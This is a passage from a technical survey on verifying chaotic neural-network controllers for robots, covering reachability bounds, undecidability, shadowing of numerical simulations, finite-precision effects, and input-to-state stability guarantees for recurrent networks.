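apart from logarithms and a factor that depends only on $n$. Here $\rho$ is the lowest density of samples relative to uniform sampling, and $\kappa$ measures how sharp the set's corners are. Around the tip of a flat 15-degree corner, for example, only 1/24 of a small disc lies inside the set, so few samples land there. Liu and colleagues prove that this many runs are enough and, for fine accuracy and sufficiently sharp corners, that no method using only the end points of independent runs can manage with substantially fewer in the worst case.

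With $\mu=0.5$ per second, $e^{\mu T}$ reaches 100 after 9.2 seconds. In four dimensions, the number of runs must then be $10^8$ times as large as at the start. In a contracting system, the same factor shrinks over time, so fewer runs are needed. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a two-dimensional system that contracts as it spirals inwards needed about 30,000 samples at the start but only about 100 after 2.75 time units.

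They also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links, whose states have four, six and eight dimensions. Based on the measured rates, halving the error would take about 8 times as many runs for the two-link arm, 15 times for the three-link arm and 25 times for the four-link arm. Choosing some of the starting states to push the end points outwards improved accuracy, but this method also became less effective as the dimension rose.

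The lower bound is less discouraging for chaotic controllers than it looks, because its worst cases expand at the same rate in every direction and their trajectories move apart without limit. A bounded chaotic system has to fold sets back on themselves, and it often shrinks them in some directions while stretching them in others. In the logistic map, the number of samples needed to cover the reachable set stops rising once that set fills the interval. The bound also doesn't apply to tools that use the system's equations or choose each run based on earlier ones.

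### What no algorithm can decide

All these computational requirements are for a fixed time. No algorithm can correctly decide for every network whether the system will *ever* enter a danger zone. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves this for ReLU controllers with a trivial plant, integer weights and a single starting state. The problem remains undecidable for networks with only three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, or with a single hidden layer. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four units wide can carry out any computation if it is applied repeatedly to its own output.

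The reason is that an exact number can store unlimited information. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) explains how a recurrent network with rational weights can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by keeping each of its stacks of symbols in the activity of one neuron. One way to encode a stack is to write its symbols as digits in base 4, with the digit 1 for a zero and 3 for a one. A stack with a one above a zero becomes

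$$q=\frac34+\frac1{16}=0.8125$$

To remove the top symbol, the network multiplies $q$ by 4 and subtracts the top digit, 3, which leaves 0.25, the code for a lone zero. Adding a symbol reverses these steps. With two such stacks, the network can run any program. Determining whether it ever reaches a certain state is then equivalent to determining whether the program ever stops, which Turing proved undecidable.

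Removing a symbol multiplies errors in $q$ by four, much as a chaotic map amplifies them. The hundredth digit becomes the first after 99 removals and can then change everything the network does. But noise of size 0.001 in $q$ destroys the digits beyond about the fifth, so this construction no longer works.

Tolerating small errors can also make a question decidable. *Verisig* (2018), a method for verifying networks with smooth response curves, relies on a property called δ-decidability. The tool may relax every condition in the problem by a small amount $\delta$ that the user chooses. It then either proves that the danger is unreachable or reports that the system could reach it under the relaxed conditions. For runs of limited length, an algorithm can always produce one of these two results, and it produces the proof if the controller has enough margin for error.

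In a chaotic system, a reachability tool's error margin grows quickly. If the tool allows an error of a millionth at each step of the logistic map, after about twenty steps it may report a collision that no real trajectory would produce.

If the controller is a ReLU network with rational weights and the plant is linear, a time limit makes the problem decidable even without any tolerance. Each unit is either on or off at each step, so an algorithm can check every one of the finitely many patterns, though this can take an enormous amount of computation. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, found that a length limit has a similar effect in networks that assign weights to strings of symbols. No algorithm can find the highest-weighted string in general, but if the string's length may grow only polynomially with the size of the problem,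 the task becomes decidable. It is still NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

A controller in a real robot has finite memory, so it can't store an endless stack. If the plant is also a digital simulation, the whole closed loop has finitely many states, and a computer could in principle run it until a state repeats. This is impractical because eight 32-bit memory units alone have $2^{256}$ possible contents, about $10^{77}$. It also doesn't work for a real robot, because a physical plant has a continuous state.

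The undecidability theorems rule out a single algorithm that settles every case, but they don't show that any particular controller is impossible to verify. Their proofs use networks built to imitate computers. An engineer can still prove that one chosen controller has some property for all time, as the one-line proof does for the logistic map. The engineer can also make a safety proof easier to find by choosing the network's structure and limiting its outputs beforehand.

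## When can a simulation of a chaotic controller be trusted?

When a reachability tool's sets become too wide to prove anything, engineers usually fall back on simulation. But simulating a chaotic system also magnifies numerical errors. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, solved the Lorenz equations twice from the same starting point, with error tolerances of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$. After 50 time units, the first run was at about (2.0, 3.7, 10.0) and the second at (−3.4, −5.4, 17.8), yet plots of the two runs look the same. At least one run had diverged from the true trajectory from that starting point. A run that diverges can still be informative if it stays close to the true trajectory from a different starting point, and the shadowing lemma gives conditions under which it does.

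### A true trajectory from a slightly different start

Let $f$ be the exact rule that takes one state to the next. A computed run $x_0,x_1,x_2,\dots$ is a δ-pseudo-orbit if every single step is accurate to within $\delta$. A true trajectory from $y$ ε-shadows the run if it stays within $\varepsilon$ of it at every step:

$$|f(x_k)-x_{k+1}|<\delta,\qquad |f^k(y)-x_k|<\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }k$$

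Here $f^k$ means $f$ applied $k$ times.

Suppose a computer rounds the logistic map $4x(1-x)$ to two decimal places. From 0.3 it computes 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.51. The true trajectory from 0.3 is at 0.32 on the sixth step, far from the computed 0.51. But the true trajectory from about 0.2972 stays within 0.01 of the computed run at all six steps.

Chandramoorthy and Wang (2020), in *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing*, find shadows in one-dimensional maps like this one by working backwards. Both 0.15 and 0.85 lead to 0.51. The shadow takes 0.15 because the computed run came from there, and making the same choice at each earlier step leads back to 0.2972. The method works because errors that grow when the map runs forwards shrink when it runs backwards.

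### Why the errors don't pile up

In more dimensions, some directions stretch and others contract. The lemma requires a clean separation between them. Spoto and Milani (2015), in *Shadowing Lemma and Chaotic Orbit Determination*, state it for a diffeomorphism, which is a smooth map with a smooth inverse. A closed, bounded set that $f$ maps onto itself is hyperbolic if the small displacements at each of its points split into a stable part $S$ and an unstable part $U$. The derivative $Df$ must carry each part at one point to the same part at the next, and constants $C>0$ and $0<r<1$ must exist such that

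$$|Df^{m}v|\le Cr^m|v|\ \text{ for } v\in S,\qquad |Df^{-m}v|\le Cr^m|v|\ \text{ for } v\in U$$

for every $m\ge0$. The lemma then promises that, for any $\varepsilon>0$, some $\delta>0$ is small enough that a true trajectory ε-shadows every δ-pseudo-orbit near the set, however long it is.

A map that doubles $x$ and halves $y$ shows why. Suppose each computed step adds an error of up to $\delta$ to both coordinates. Errors in $y$ halve at every later step, so their total never exceeds $\delta+\delta/2+\delta/4+\dots=2\delta$. Errors in $x$ double, so after $N$ steps the true trajectory from the same start can be $(2^N-1)\delta$ away. But if we instead choose the true trajectory that matches $x$ at the last step, the errors in $x$ halve with each step backwards, and the mismatch in $x$ is always below $\delta$. *Backpropagation in Hyperbolic Chaos via Adjoint Shadowing* (Ni, 2022) describes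 the same approach for hyperbolic systems in general. It splits each error into a stable and an unstable part, carries the stable part forwards and the unstable part backwards, and adds up contributions that shrink geometrically.

### What a verifier gains

Shadowing makes simulated failures credible. If a simulated robot ends up more than $\varepsilon$ inside a danger zone and the run has an ε-shadow, then some true trajectory also enters the danger zone. A simulated success shows only that one true trajectory succeeds. Trajectories from other starting points may still fail, however close those points are to the simulated one.

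The shadow may also start from a state that the robot never starts in. For example, designers may always set the controller's initial memory to exactly zero, whereas the shadow may have to start with a memory value of a billionth. This can happen even when the simulator reproduces a digital controller's arithmetic bit for bit and approximates only the plant's motion, because the lemma allows any part of the shadow's starting state to differ from the simulation's.

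Corless prefers to keep the initial condition unchanged and interpret a computed run as the exact trajectory of a slightly disturbed system. An engineer can measure the disturbance by substituting the run back into the equations. In the two Lorenz runs, it was at most about $1.6\times10^{-4}$ and $2.4\times10^{-5}$, far larger than the tolerances. A proof of containment that allows for disturbances of that size also covers the simulated run. This interpretation suits a robot whose friction and motor strength are uncertain anyway, and it doesn't require hyperbolicity.

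Shadowing could also help an accident investigator who has noisy records of a chaotic machine. Spoto and Milani simulated noisy observations of the standard map, a two-variable system with both regular and chaotic trajectories, and fitted a single true trajectory to the whole record. The fit worked over a longer time than the motion could be predicted from the starting state alone. In double precision, the calculation broke down about 180 steps on either side of the middle of the record. The results were much less certain when they also had to estimate an unknown parameter of the system.

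### When no true trajectory is nearby

Few systems are hyperbolic everywhere. *A Shadowing Lemma Approach to Global Error Analysis for Initial Value ODEs* notes that the logistic and Hénon maps are hyperbolic only on average. The logistic map hardly stretches distances near 0.5, so a backward step that lands there magnifies errors. This is why the largest mismatch in the two-decimal example is at 0.54.

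With a coefficient of 4, some true trajectory stays within roughly $10^{-8}$ of a double-precision run forever. In terms of the angle $\theta$, where $x=\sin^2\theta$, a rounding error of $10^{-16}$ in $x$ amounts to at most about $10^{-8}$, and every backward step halves the error.

Lowering the coefficient to 3.9 as a safety margin removes this assurance. The backward search fails if the shadow would have to take a value even slightly above the map's new maximum of 0.975, because no earlier value leads to it. In double precision, this can happen only when the signal comes within about $10^{-8}$ of 0.5, which would typically take roughly a hundred million steps.

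In several dimensions, a run can lose its shadow much sooner if one direction contracts for a while and then expands, so that its exponent over short periods fluctuates about zero. Suppose every true trajectory starts with $y$ between −1 and 1, and $y$ halves at each of 40 steps and then doubles at each of 20. After the halvings, every true $y$ is smaller than $10^{-12}$ in magnitude. If the simulation then makes an error of $10^{-6}$, the doublings magnify it to about 1, while every true $y$ stays below $10^{-6}$ in magnitude, so no true trajectory that started in that range stays near the simulated one. The same thing happens in the slowly varying logistic map that Capiński and Simó studied, where rounding makes a smooth attractor look chaotic.

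How long a shadow lasts therefore depends on the system. Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi (1987), in *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?*, posed the problem for systems in which errors double at every step and calculations carry about 15 digits. Later researchers found a shadow that lasted 333,000 steps for the Hénon map. But Tikhomirov (2014), in *Shadowing in linear skew products*, gives a sharp estimate for one class of systems. This estimate indicates that a conjecture by Hammel and colleagues about the length of typical shadows does not extend to higher dimensions.

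An engineer can't determine just once for a whole design whether its chaos is hyperbolic, either. In *Stability, sensitivity and optimisation of chaotic acoustic oscillations*, Huhn and Magri (2019) varied the heat source in a single model of sound in a combustion chamber and found both hyperbolic and non-hyperbolic chaos.

### Kinks, contacts and resets

Learned controllers and walking robots often lack the smoothness or invertibility that the lemma requires, whether or not they are hyperbolic. A network of tanh neurons is smooth, and with a constant input it is invertible if its recurrent weight matrix is. A ReLU network isn't smooth, because each unit has a kink at zero. It may not be invertible either, because a unit gives the same output for every negative input and so can map different states to the same state.

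Shadowing sometimes survives kinks. Two ReLU units are enough to build the tent map, which rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak at $x=\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $x=1$:

$$T(x)=s\max(0,x)-2s\max\!\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right)$$

Coven, Kan and Yorke (1988), in *Pseudo-Orbit Shadowing in the Family of Tent Maps*, proved that shadowing holds for almost all slopes $s$ between $\sqrt2$ and 2, though every range of slopes, however narrow, contains exceptions. They also proved that every pseudo-orbit lies close to a true orbit of a tent map with a perhaps slightly larger slope. A simulated run of a ReLU controller may thus be close to a true run of a slightly different controller.

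Small timing errors at contact can cause large velocity errors. Suppose a foot hits the ground at 1 metre per second and rebounds at half that speed. If the simulated foot lands a millisecond late, its velocity differs from the true one by 1.5 metres per second during that millisecond, even if the two motions are otherwise almost identical. A definition that lets the shadow run slightly ahead of or behind the simulation would remove this problem. For the Lorenz equations, such a definition let researchers find shadows lasting about 100,000 time units instead of 10. Allowing these timing differences doesn't help if the foot sticks, because many different impact speeds then lead to the same state.

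A spiking neuron's reset can prevent shadowing. For example, a neuron might replace its stored value $v$ with $v/2+1/2$ at each step, and fire and reset to zero if $v$ reaches 1. Starting from zero, its exact value after $n$ steps is $1-2^{-n}$, so it never fires. In single precision (about 7 digits), the value rounds up to 1 at step 25, so the neuron fires every 25 steps. In double precision it fires every 54 steps. No true trajectory that starts below the threshold ever fires, so none can shadow the simulation. An engineer who relies on simulation therefore has to check that the neurons' behaviour doesn't depend on margins as small as the rounding errors.

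### A perfect simulation that goes to zero

Even a simulation run with no error can mislead. The doubling map, $x\to2x \bmod 1$, doubles a number and drops the integer part. In binary, this shifts every digit one place to the left and deletes the digit that crosses the point. For example, 0.8125 is 0.1101 in binary, and the map takes it to 0.101, 0.01, 0.1 and then 0.

A computer performs these shifts without rounding, but it stores only finitely many digits, so every run eventually reaches zero. *When Chaos Meets Computers* (Li, 2018) proved that in double precision this takes about 53 steps on average and at most 1,074. For the tent map with slope 2, the average is about 54, and Li's test from 1,000 random starting points gave 54.03.

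A typical true trajectory of the doubling map starts from a number whose binary digits never settle into a repeating pattern, and it visits all parts of the interval equally often. The computed trajectory is also true, so it shadows itself with $\varepsilon=0$, but it is one of the exceptional trajectories that end at zero. A start drawn at random from all real numbers in the interval has probability zero of producing one. A robot that used the doubling map to wander would stop wandering after about 53 steps, and checking for shadowing would not reveal the problem.

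### Every digital controller repeats itself

The logistic map avoids this quick collapse because rounding keeps supplying new digits. But a digital controller has finitely many states, so with constant input and no random numbers it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat the same cycle forever.

Corless reports that the length of the longest cycles grows roughly as the square root of the number of available values. In half precision (16 bits), 15,361 values lie between 0 and 1, so a controller whose memory is a single such number would typically start repeating after about a hundred steps. With eight 32-bit memory units, the square root is about $10^{38}$, so repetition would normally take far longer than the robot's lifetime. Some starting values can still lead to short cycles. For example, the logistic map stays at its fixed point of 0.75 if it starts there.

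Changing sensor readings can keep a small controller from repeating, because they act as fresh input. But a robot wedged against a wall may receive constant readings just when it needs to search for a way out. With constant input and a finite set of states, the controller eventually enters a cycle, and if that cycle contains no hard turn, the robot stays stuck.

Finite precision also makes some controllers easier to check. Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems on Digital Computers*, examined the map $x\to\beta x \bmod 1$ in single precision, which has only about a billion possible starting values. They found every cycle and how many starting values lead to each. For $\beta=3/2$, the computed map has just ten cycles, the longest with 11,050 steps. At 100 steps a second, a robot would complete that cycle in under two minutes.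 An engineer could analyse a controller whose memory is a single 32-bit value in the same way, for each constant input of interest. The results would apply to the program itself rather than to an idealised version of it.

### Close to a true run, but not to a typical one

Chandramoorthy and Wang show that even a shadow that never settles can be unrepresentative. Suppose the true system is the tent map with slope 2, which peaks at 0.5, and the simulation uses a version that peaks at 0.55. Almost every run of either map visits all parts of the interval equally often, so the simulation spends 55 per cent of its steps below 0.55. The true trajectory that shadows it must be below 0.5 exactly when the simulation is below 0.55. It therefore spends 55 per cent of its steps below 0.5, while a typical true trajectory spends 50 per cent there.

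The simulation's own statistics are correct in this example, so a simulation with an atypical shadow can still produce correct averages. But staying close to a true trajectory, a common reason for trusting those averages, doesn't justify trusting them here, because almost all the shadows are atypical even though almost all true trajectories are typical.

In another example, Chandramoorthy and Wang alter the tent map in a way that makes its long-run statistics wrong. They add ripples with slopes of about 2.2 and 1.8 instead of 2. With the coarsest ripples, long runs visit the third quarter of the interval about 1.5 times as often as the first. Finer ripples bring the map's values closer to the original but leave the slopes just as wrong. The two maps eventually look identical on a plot, but the histogram of a long run of the rippled map is jagged instead of flat.

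### Simulators learned from data

Engineers increasingly train networks to imitate a plant, then use them as simulators. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, tested how well this works for chaotic systems. They trained networks on 10,000 points from a Lorenz trajectory to predict the state 0.01 time units later. Some learned only to match the next state. Others also learned to match its derivatives, by minimising

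$$\lVert F_{\text{nn}}(x)-F(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert dF_{\text{nn}}(x)-dF(x)\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the true map, $F_{\text{nn}}$ is the network, $dF$ and $dF_{\text{nn}}$ are their matrices of derivatives, and $\lambda$ here sets the weight of the second term.

Both kinds of network made accurate short-term predictions, but their long runs differed greatly. The table gives the Wasserstein distance between the learned and true distributions of states, and the error in the Lyapunov exponents.

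| Network | Distribution error, states only | With derivatives | Exponent error, states only | With derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple feedforward | 18.97 | 0.68 | 9.70 | 0.01 |
| ResNet | 1.36 | 0.14 | 10.85 | 0.01 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.54 | 1.31 | 22.16 | 0.05 |

The networks trained on states alone got the largest exponent about right but got the strongly negative one wrong; its true value is about −14.5. An engineer who compared only the largest exponent would have missed this error.

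Park and colleagues use shadowing to explain the difference. If the true system is uniformly hyperbolic and a network matches its values and derivatives closely all along the network's own run, then a true trajectory shadows that run. The error in the learned statistics then has two possible sources:

$$W_1(\mu,\mu_{\text{nn}})\le W_1(\mu,\mu_{\text{sh}})+W_1(\mu_{\text{sh}},\mu_{\text{nn}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of states on typical true trajectories, $\mu_{\text{sh}}$ is the distribution on the shadow, and $\mu_{\text{nn}}$ is the distribution on the network's run. Close shadowing makes the second term small. The first term is small only if the shadow is typical, which the theorem has to assume. Park and colleagues trained networks on the tent map with ripples that matched its values and derivatives well but still produced the wrong statistics and exponents.

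The theorem's condition is hard to check for a robot. A small average error on test data doesn't show that the network stays accurate along the trajectories it generates. Park and colleagues could calculate the true derivatives because they had the equations, but a robot's log contains only states and actions. They acknowledge that estimating derivatives can take a lot of computation in large systems. Still, training on derivatives worked well even on most of the tested systems that are not uniformly hyperbolic, so it is a sensible precaution where a physics model can supply the derivatives.

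### How far to trust long-run averages

Researchers disagree about how often simulated averages go wrong. Corless considers them reliable for nearly all practical purposes if the solver adjusts its step size and the user repeats the run with different tolerances, but regards why they are reliable as an open problem. Boghosian and colleagues found errors of up to 14 per cent in averages of powers of $x$ for $\beta=4/3$, even when they included every possible starting value, and argue that higher precision would not remove these errors. Their map is a severe test because it has only one variable and therefore few states to visit, but it is about as simple as the signal generator a designer might put into a robot.

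Xu and Campbell (2023), in *Embracing the chaos*, show what an engineer would need to know to bound such an error. They studied flows, long chains of transformations that turn simple random numbers into samples from a complicated distribution. After fewer than 100 transformations, the numerical error was as large as the spread of the samples, yet the samples as a group remained accurate. For a quantity $g$ that never exceeds $U$ in size and changes by at most $\ell$ per unit change in state, they proved

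$$\big|\mathbb E\,g(X_N)-\mathbb E\,g(\hat X_N)\big|\le \ell\varepsilon+2U\,D_{\text{TV}}(\xi_0,q_0)$$

Here $X_N$ and $\hat X_N$ are the exact and computed states after $N$ steps, $q_0$ is the distribution of the intended starts, and $\xi_0$ is the distribution of the shadows' starts. The total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

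The bound doesn't grow with $N$ as long as the shadows stay within $\varepsilon$, and Xu and Campbell provide a test that estimates $\varepsilon$. But $\xi_0$ is generally hard to determine. For the doubling map, every computed run starts from a number with finitely many binary digits, and a uniform distribution over the real numbers in $[0,1)$ gives such numbers zero probability. $D_{\text{TV}}$ is therefore 1, and the bound allows the largest possible error.

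The solver can also create the chaos. Corless simulated a simple model of a star's motion with a fixed time step. With a step of 1.18 the motion was regular, at about 1.234 it looked chaotic, and at about 1.266 it was regular again. The error was visible in the energy, which should have stayed constant but varied by as much as twice its starting value. A robot with motors and friction has no constant energy to check, so an engineer who sees it wander out of a corner in simulation should repeat the run with a smaller time step before crediting the controller.

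## Can a recurrent controller be chaotic and still provably bounded?

For many recurrent networks, an engineer can prove from the equations that the network's memory will stay within some range, whether or not the network is chaotic. A simulation shows only that the memory stayed in range during that run. Control theory also offers two stronger guarantees, input-to-state stability (ISS) and incremental input-to-state stability (δISS). A network that receives input can satisfy ISS and still be chaotic, but δISS rules out chaos. These guarantees cover only the network, so they don't limit where the robot goes.

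### Bounds that come free with the design

The tanh function maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. If every neuron's state is the output of a tanh, it stays in that range after the first step, for any weights and inputs. This proves that all 256 neurons in the chaotic reservoir that Matsuki and colleagues trained stay bounded, whether the strength $g$ is 2.2, 12 or any other value.

ReLU units have no such protection, since a single unit that feeds twice its output back to itself can double at every step. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard recurrent design, falls in between. It stores its memory in cells outside the squashing function and updates each cell $c$ by

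$$c'=f\,c+i\,g$$

The gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the gate $i$ sets how much of a new value $g$ to add. Both gates are between 0 and 1, and $g$ is between −1 and 1. If $f$ never exceeds some $\bar f<1$, a memory value that starts within $\pm1/(1-\bar f)$ stays within that range.

*A recurrent neural network without chaos* (Laurent and von Brecht, 2016) describes a two-unit LSTM that is chaotic without any input. Laurent and von Brecht started it from 100,000 states within about $10^{-7}$ of one point, and after 200 steps the final states covered essentially the whole attractor. Yet its weights limit the two forget gates to at most about 0.9997 and 0.9975, so the cell states stay within about ±2,982 and ±404. These bounds are wide, but the LSTM's output lies between −1 and 1.

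Designers can also build in a bound. In *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model*, Salem (2016) gives the unsquashed state a fixed linear term, which in the simplest case multiplies the old state by a constant $\alpha$ at each step. If the rest of the update never exceeds $d$ in magnitude, the state eventually stays within about $d/(1-\alpha)$, which is 20 for $\alpha=0.9$ and $d=2$. Salem also allows $\alpha=1$ and ReLU units, but neither guarantees a bound. With $\alpha=1$, a constant bias can make the state grow forever, and with ReLU units there may be no finite $d$.

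### Tying the size of the state to its inputs

A fixed range doesn't tell an engineer whether the network calms down when its inputs do. ISS does. In the form that De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, use, a network with state $x_k$, inputs $u$ and biases $b$ is ISS if

$$\lVert x_k\rVert\le\beta(\lVert x_0\rVert,k)+\gamma_u\Big(\max_{z<k}\lVert u_z\rVert\Big)+\gamma_b(\lVert b\rVert)$$

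The term $\beta$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the starting state's effect on the bound disappears over time. The functions $\gamma_u$ and $\gamma_b$ are zero at zero and increase from there.

If the inputs and biases are all zero, only the fading term remains and every trajectory shrinks to zero, which excludes chaos. Otherwise the inequality puts the state inside a ball and doesn't restrict how it moves there. For example, let $x$ and $u$ lie between 0 and 1, and let

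$$x_{k+1}=4u_k\,x_k(1-x_k)$$

Since $4x(1-x)$ is at most 1, $x_{k+1}$ is at most $u_k$, so the system is input-to-state stable (ISS). With $u=0$, the state drops to zero after one step. With $u$ held at 1, the system is the logistic map, which is chaotic.

### A network that goes quiet without input

Laurent and von Brecht designed the Chaos-Free Network (CFN) to rule out chaos when no input arrives. De Carli and colleagues write one layer of it as

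$$h_{k+1}=f_k\circ\tanh(h_k)+i_k\circ\tilde h_k,\qquad \tilde h_k=\tanh(W u_k+b)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_k$ and input gate $i_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on both the input and the present state. The candidate $\tilde h_k$, the new material for the memory, depends on the input alone.

Each of the layer's two terms is smaller than 1 in absolute value, so every entry of $h$ stays between −2 and 2 for any weights and inputs.

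ISS takes slightly more work. Because the inputs and states are bounded, the forget gate can't exceed some $\bar\sigma_f<1$, which an engineer can calculate from the weights. Each step then keeps at most a fraction $\bar\sigma_f$ of the old state's size and adds at most $\lVert W\rVert\lVert u\rVert+\lVert b\rVert$. Summing the geometric series gives

$$\lVert h_k\rVert\le\bar\sigma_f^{\,k}\lVert h_0\rVert+\frac{\lVert W\rVert\max\lVert u\rVert+\lVert b\rVert}{1-\bar\sigma_f}$$

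A stack of such layers is also ISS. De Carli and colleagues therefore need no special training or later check to obtain the property.

The name "chaos-free" describes the network without input. Laurent and von Brecht's original has no bias in the candidate, and they prove that without input every trajectory goes to zero. The version with a candidate bias can keep moving, because the bias acts like a constant input. Take a single unit whose forget gate is fixed at 0.9, whose candidate is fixed at 0.9, and whose input gate closes as $h$ rises past 0.6:

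$$h'=0.9\tanh(h)+\frac{0.9}{1+e^{50h-30}}$$

Starting from 1, it goes to 0.685, 0.548 and 1.287, then settles into a cycle of about 1.19, 0.75 and 0.57. Two copies that start at different points of the cycle never come together, even though they receive the same input.

ISS doesn't always give the tighter bound. This unit's candidate bias is about 1.47, so the ISS formula limits the state to 14.7, while the box already limits it to 2. The formula gives the tighter limit when inputs and biases are small.

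### Forcing trajectories together

δISS compares two trajectories, $a$ and $b$, of the same network:

$$\lVert x_k^a-x_k^b\rVert\le\beta_\delta(\lVert x_0^a-x_0^b\rVert,k)+\gamma_{\delta u}\Big(\max_{z<k}\lVert u_z^a-u_z^b\rVert\Big)$$

If two runs of the network receive the same inputs, the last term is zero and the gap between their states shrinks to zero, wherever they started. In a chaotic network, a small gap would grow, so δISS rules out chaos in the network for every permitted input.

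De Carli and colleagues prove that a CFN layer is δISS if

$$\rho=\bar\sigma_f+\tfrac14\lVert R_f\rVert+\tfrac14\lVert R_i\rVert\,\bar\phi<1$$

Here $R_f$ and $R_i$ are the weights from the state to the two gates, and $\bar\phi$ is the largest possible size of the candidate. For the unit that cycles, $R_f$ is 0 and $R_i$ is −50, so $\rho=0.9+12.5\times0.9=12.15$.

The CFNs that De Carli and colleagues trained consistently violated this condition, so engineers couldn't use it to certify those networks. The networks might still have had δISS, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

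Their remedy is the Decoupled-Gate Network (DGN), a CFN with $R_f$ and $R_i$ set to zero. Two copies that receive the same input have the same gates and the same candidate in the first layer, so they differ only in the term $f\tanh(h)$. Each step therefore shrinks the gap between their first-layer states to at most $\bar\sigma_f$ times its previous size. Once the first layers agree, the same argument applies to the next layer, so every DGN is δISS, whatever its trained weights. Convergence may still be slow. In a single layer with $\bar\sigma_f=0.9$, the gap is guaranteed to fall to a thousandth of its initial size after 66 steps, but with $\bar\sigma_f=0.99$ the same guarantee requires 688 steps.

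δISS makes a controller with memory much easier to verify. D'Amico, La Bella and Farina (2022), in *An incremental input-to-state stability condition*, point out that an engineer can estimate a δISS network's state from its inputs alone. An accident investigator with a long enough sensor log could start a copy of the network from any memory state and run it on the logged inputs, and the copy's state would converge to the real network's. Given the recent inputs, a reachability tool could likewise analyse a robot that has been running for an hour without treating its memory as unknown.

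D'Amico and colleagues also give a test for a broader class of networks. A tanh network $x_{k+1}=\tanh(Ax_k+Bu_k)$ passes if there is a diagonal matrix $P$ with positive entries such that $A^{\mathsf T}PA-P$ is negative definite. In effect, some weighting of the neurons must make the gap between two trajectories with the same input shrink at every step. This requires all eigenvalues of $A$ to have magnitude below 1, so the chaotic reservoir with $g=2.2$ fails. With zero input, the reservoir does lack δISS, because its resting state at zero is unstable and a trajectory that starts slightly away from it moves farther away.

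Overcautious tests of this kind rule out useful networks. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) derives sharper conditions for contraction, a closely related property in which distances between trajectories shrink exponentially. It notes that a larger set of permitted weights directly improves what a network can express. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses recurrent equilibrium networks, which are contracting by design, so an ordinary training algorithm can change their parameters freely.

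### What stability cost in two benchmarks

De Carli and colleagues tested whether their networks could model two industrial processes. One is a reactor in which a flow of alkali controls acidity, and the other is a set of four water tanks fed by two pumps. They measured "fit", which is 100 minus the size of the prediction error as a percentage of the output's variation around its mean.

| Network | How it obtains δISS | Reactor | Four tanks |
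|---|---|---|---|
| CFN | No guarantee | 96.1 | 94.03 |
| DGN | By design | 95.6 | 92.55 |
| LSTM, earlier study | Penalty in training | 96.5 | Not tested |
| GRU, earlier study | Penalty in training | Not tested | 97.0 |

The score for the GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler relative of the LSTM, comes from different data on the same tank system, so it isn't directly comparable. The reactor scores come from a single test sequence, while the tank scores for the CFN and DGN are averages over 45 ways of dividing the data.

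The differences look larger when expressed as errors. The DGN's error was about 13 per cent larger than the CFN's on the reactor and 25 per cent larger on the tanks. Excluding the first 25 steps of the tank test, when the networks are still recovering from an unknown start, raises the scores to 96.22 for the CFN and 95.50 for the DGN and reduces the gap in error to 19 per cent.

De Carli and colleagues consider this worth accepting for an unconditional guarantee, and it probably is for a model of a slow chemical process. But they used the networks to model plants, not to control them, and neither benchmark involves searching for a way out when stuck.

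Loss of memory may be a greater drawback on other tasks. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) shows that damping in trainable oscillator networks limits how far back in time training can assign credit. The limit is $(2/\gamma)\ln(1/\epsilon)$, where $\gamma$ is the weakest damping and $\epsilon$ is the smallest useful fraction of the training signal. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and damping at the paper's measured stability floor, $\gamma=0.121$, this is about 76 time units. Weaker damping of 0.077 would extend it to about 120 but is below the floor. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) derives a related limit for forecasting: to predict slowly fading effects more accurately, a stable recurrent network has to operate closer to the edge of instability.

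### Proving that a network is chaotic

If a robot needs chaos to get unstuck, its designers may want to certify the chaos as well as the bound. Chen and Aihara, in *Chaos and Asymptotical Stability in Discrete-time Neural Networks*, do both for the same network. Its neurons follow

$$y_i(t+1)=k\,y_i(t)+\sum_j\omega_{ij}x_j(t)+a_i-\omega_{ii}a_{0i},\qquad x_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_i/\epsilon}}$$

where $k$ is the fraction of its internal state that a neuron keeps, $\omega_{ij}$ are connection strengths, $a_i$ and $a_{0i}$ are biases, and $\epsilon$ sets how steep the response is.

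Their proof of chaos relies on finding a snap-back repeller, which is a fixed point that pushes away all nearby states, but from whose neighbourhood some other state eventually lands exactly on it. The logistic map has one at 0.75, where each step doubles a small deviation. The state 0.6294 is in its neighbourhood, because the map stretches distances everywhere between the two, and it goes to 0.9330, then 0.25, then exactly 0.75. Marotto proved in 1978 that a snap-back repeller implies chaos, given a mild condition on the derivatives along the return path. The system then has cycles of every length above some minimum, and uncountably many starting states whose trajectories repeatedly approach one another and separate again.

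Chen and Aihara prove that their network has a snap-back repeller if the neurons' connections to themselves are strong enough and $k$ and $a_{0i}$ meet certain conditions. The bound has a separate proof. If $k$ lies between −1 and 1, then for large $t$

$$|y_i|\le\frac{d_i}{1-|k|},\qquad d_i=\sum_j|\omega_{ij}|+|a_i-\omega_{ii}a_{0i}|$$

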